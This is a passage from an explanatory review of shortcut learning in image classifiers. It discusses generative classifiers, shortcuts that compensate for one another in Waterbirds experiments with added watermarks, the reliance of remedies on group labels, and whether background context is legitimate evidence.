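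When all the models were trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for an ordinary one. The generative classifier was also more accurate on images like the training images (96.8% compared with 88.8%), and the same was true for medical and satellite images. But on data like the training data, it was slightly less accurate at detecting blond hair (91.2% compared with 92.4%) and much less accurate at detecting toxic comments (79.8% compared with 90.6%).

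The approach works when the object is a more consistent sign of the class than the background is. In the simplest generative classifier, a feature's weight is proportional to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. Suppose the background is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time, while the object's feature varies around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The object gets 20 times as much weight as the background if its feature's standard deviation is 0.15, but only 1.25 times as much if it is 0.6. In simulations with few examples and many random features, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that this kind of classifier did better than an ordinary one in the rare groups when the standard deviation was 0.15, and worse when it was 0.6. This may partly explain why the diffusion classifier described earlier depended so much on the background.

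Generative classifiers are also slow. To classify one image, they have to remove noise from several copies of it for every possible class. With 1,000 classes and ten copies per class, that would take 10,000 runs of the network.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Ordinary photographs contain many shortcuts, whereas Waterbirds was built with only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset, in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Alavi later found the same effect with a method that trains a second network mainly on the first network's mistakes. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by mismatched backgrounds but widened the gap caused by mismatched objects to 16.4 points.

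Alavi's explanation is that shortcuts often compensate for each other. Suppose a bird adds 3 to the score of the correct class, while the background and a watermark add 2 and 4 if they match the bird and subtract the same amounts if they don't. The network classifies the image correctly if the total is positive. A bird with a matching background and a misleading watermark scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network is right. If it stops using the background, the score is 3 − 4 = −1, and it is wrong. The watermark has the same weight as before, but the background no longer offsets it. The worst case, in which both mislead, improves from −3 to −1.

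To test this on photographs, Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds images. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. The table shows the results of randomising the background, the watermark, or both.

| Randomised in training | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
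|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Randomising one shortcut made the network worse on images where only the other shortcut was misleading, but performance on the worst group still improved at every step. A developer who tests for each shortcut separately could therefore conclude that a remedy has backfired even though performance on the worst group has improved.

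Partial remedies are also sensitive to editing mistakes. In another test, Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one from the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such mistakes make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, and the model can still use the watermark instead.

### Knowing the shortcut in advance

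A dataset alone can't show which of its correlations will last, so every remedy needs another source of this information, such as group labels, images with the bird outlined or paired images. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even methods that train without group labels usually need them for tuning. When Li, Kumar and Pathak tuned two such methods on overall accuracy instead, the methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were 28.9% and 32.9%, about the same as for ordinary training. The correction by Neuhaus and colleagues subtracts a bird feeder's contribution from the score for "hummingbird", but a person has to recognise the feeder first.

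Another option is to assume that shortcuts are less compact than the object. Wan and colleagues apply this to classes with fewer than 100 training images, whose images often share a background. For each such image, they take the heatmaps of the common classes with the highest predicted probabilities, favour those that form a compact region, and train the rare class's heatmap to match them. This method needs no object outlines, but some shortcuts, such as a feeder, are also compact, and heatmaps can improve without a matching change in the features the network uses.

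Alavi looked for shortcuts in the network's mistakes. A program captioned the images that the network got wrong or was unsure about, compared them with the ones the network got right most confidently, and suggested differences in context. It then edited each suspected feature and checked whether the network's scores changed. The program found both the background and the watermark, although in one run it found the watermark only after the background had been dealt with.

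Finding the shortcut was easier than removing it. Alavi compared several methods on the original Waterbirds using the same type of network. Worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 86.3% with group weighting and 92.2% with last-layer retraining. It was 93.5% with exact background swaps but 80.0% with swaps made by an image generator, because many of the generated edits didn't change the type of background.

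The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers rarely compare related methods, and that the usual tests only check whether a model avoids shortcuts its developers already know about. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore little evidence that a network ignores watermarks if nobody defined a group for them.

### Whether context is legitimate evidence

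Researchers also disagree about whether a classifier should ignore the background. On one view, context is evidence like any other. Lynch and colleagues point out that people use it too. A brown shape on a distant lake, for example, is more likely to be a duck than a grouse. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a model's last layer partly on images with random backgrounds, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell slightly. They attribute the drop to the usefulness of the backgrounds in those photographs. Khani and Liang showed in 2021, according to Alavi, that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy and affect some groups more than others.

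The loss of accuracy can be large when the object is hard to recognise. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs, each of the four artificial shortcuts matched the animal 95% of the time. A network that used the shortcuts was 99.2% accurate on similar pictures, while only about 73% accuracy was possible from the animals alone. But the network's worst-group accuracy was zero, and randomising all four shortcuts raised this to 70.9%.

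The opposing view is that a prediction should rest on the object, because contexts change and people can manipulate them. Roder and Schweighofer train their classifiers to ignore the background because contexts change. Manipulation is a weaker argument against context in particular, since ignoring the background removes only one means of manipulation. A misleading word can change CLIP's answer, but so can a patch that looks like part of another object, or a faint pattern on the object itself.

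Much of the dispute comes down to how often the correlation will hold where people use the model. The results of Kirichenko and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the point at which ignoring the background starts to pay. Assume that both groups of birds on the wrong background have the worst-group accuracy. The reported averages then imply that the ordinary network is about 99.3% accurate on birds with a matching background, and the retrained one about 94.3%. Their overall accuracy depends on the share of birds on the wrong background:

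| Birds on the wrong background | Ordinary network | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in training) | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| 22% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 76.1% | 93.0% |

The ordinary network is the better choice when fewer than about 22% of birds are on the wrong background. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because accuracy may be higher in one of the two mismatched groups than in the worst group. Biologists who leave their camera traps in place may therefore be better off with a classifier that uses the background, while those who move their traps may be better off with one that ignores it.

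Even a lasting correlation can be the wrong thing for a classifier to use if the exceptions matter most. Chest drains may predict collapsed lungs in a hospital's records for as long as doctors use them, but patients with drains have already been diagnosed, and the classifier is most useful for patients who haven't. If it relies on drains, it can miss collapsed lungs in those patients. Measuring accuracy separately for untreated patients would expose this failure, which average accuracy on the records would hide.

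A classifier could also use context only when necessary. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes a penalty that applies only under a stated condition, and uses it to make a classifier recognise a dog by its tongue if the tongue is visible and by its ears otherwise. A similar rule might let a classifier use the lake only when the bird is too distant or blurred to identify. This would keep some of the accuracy that context provides, but the classifier would still misclassify those birds when the background was misleading.
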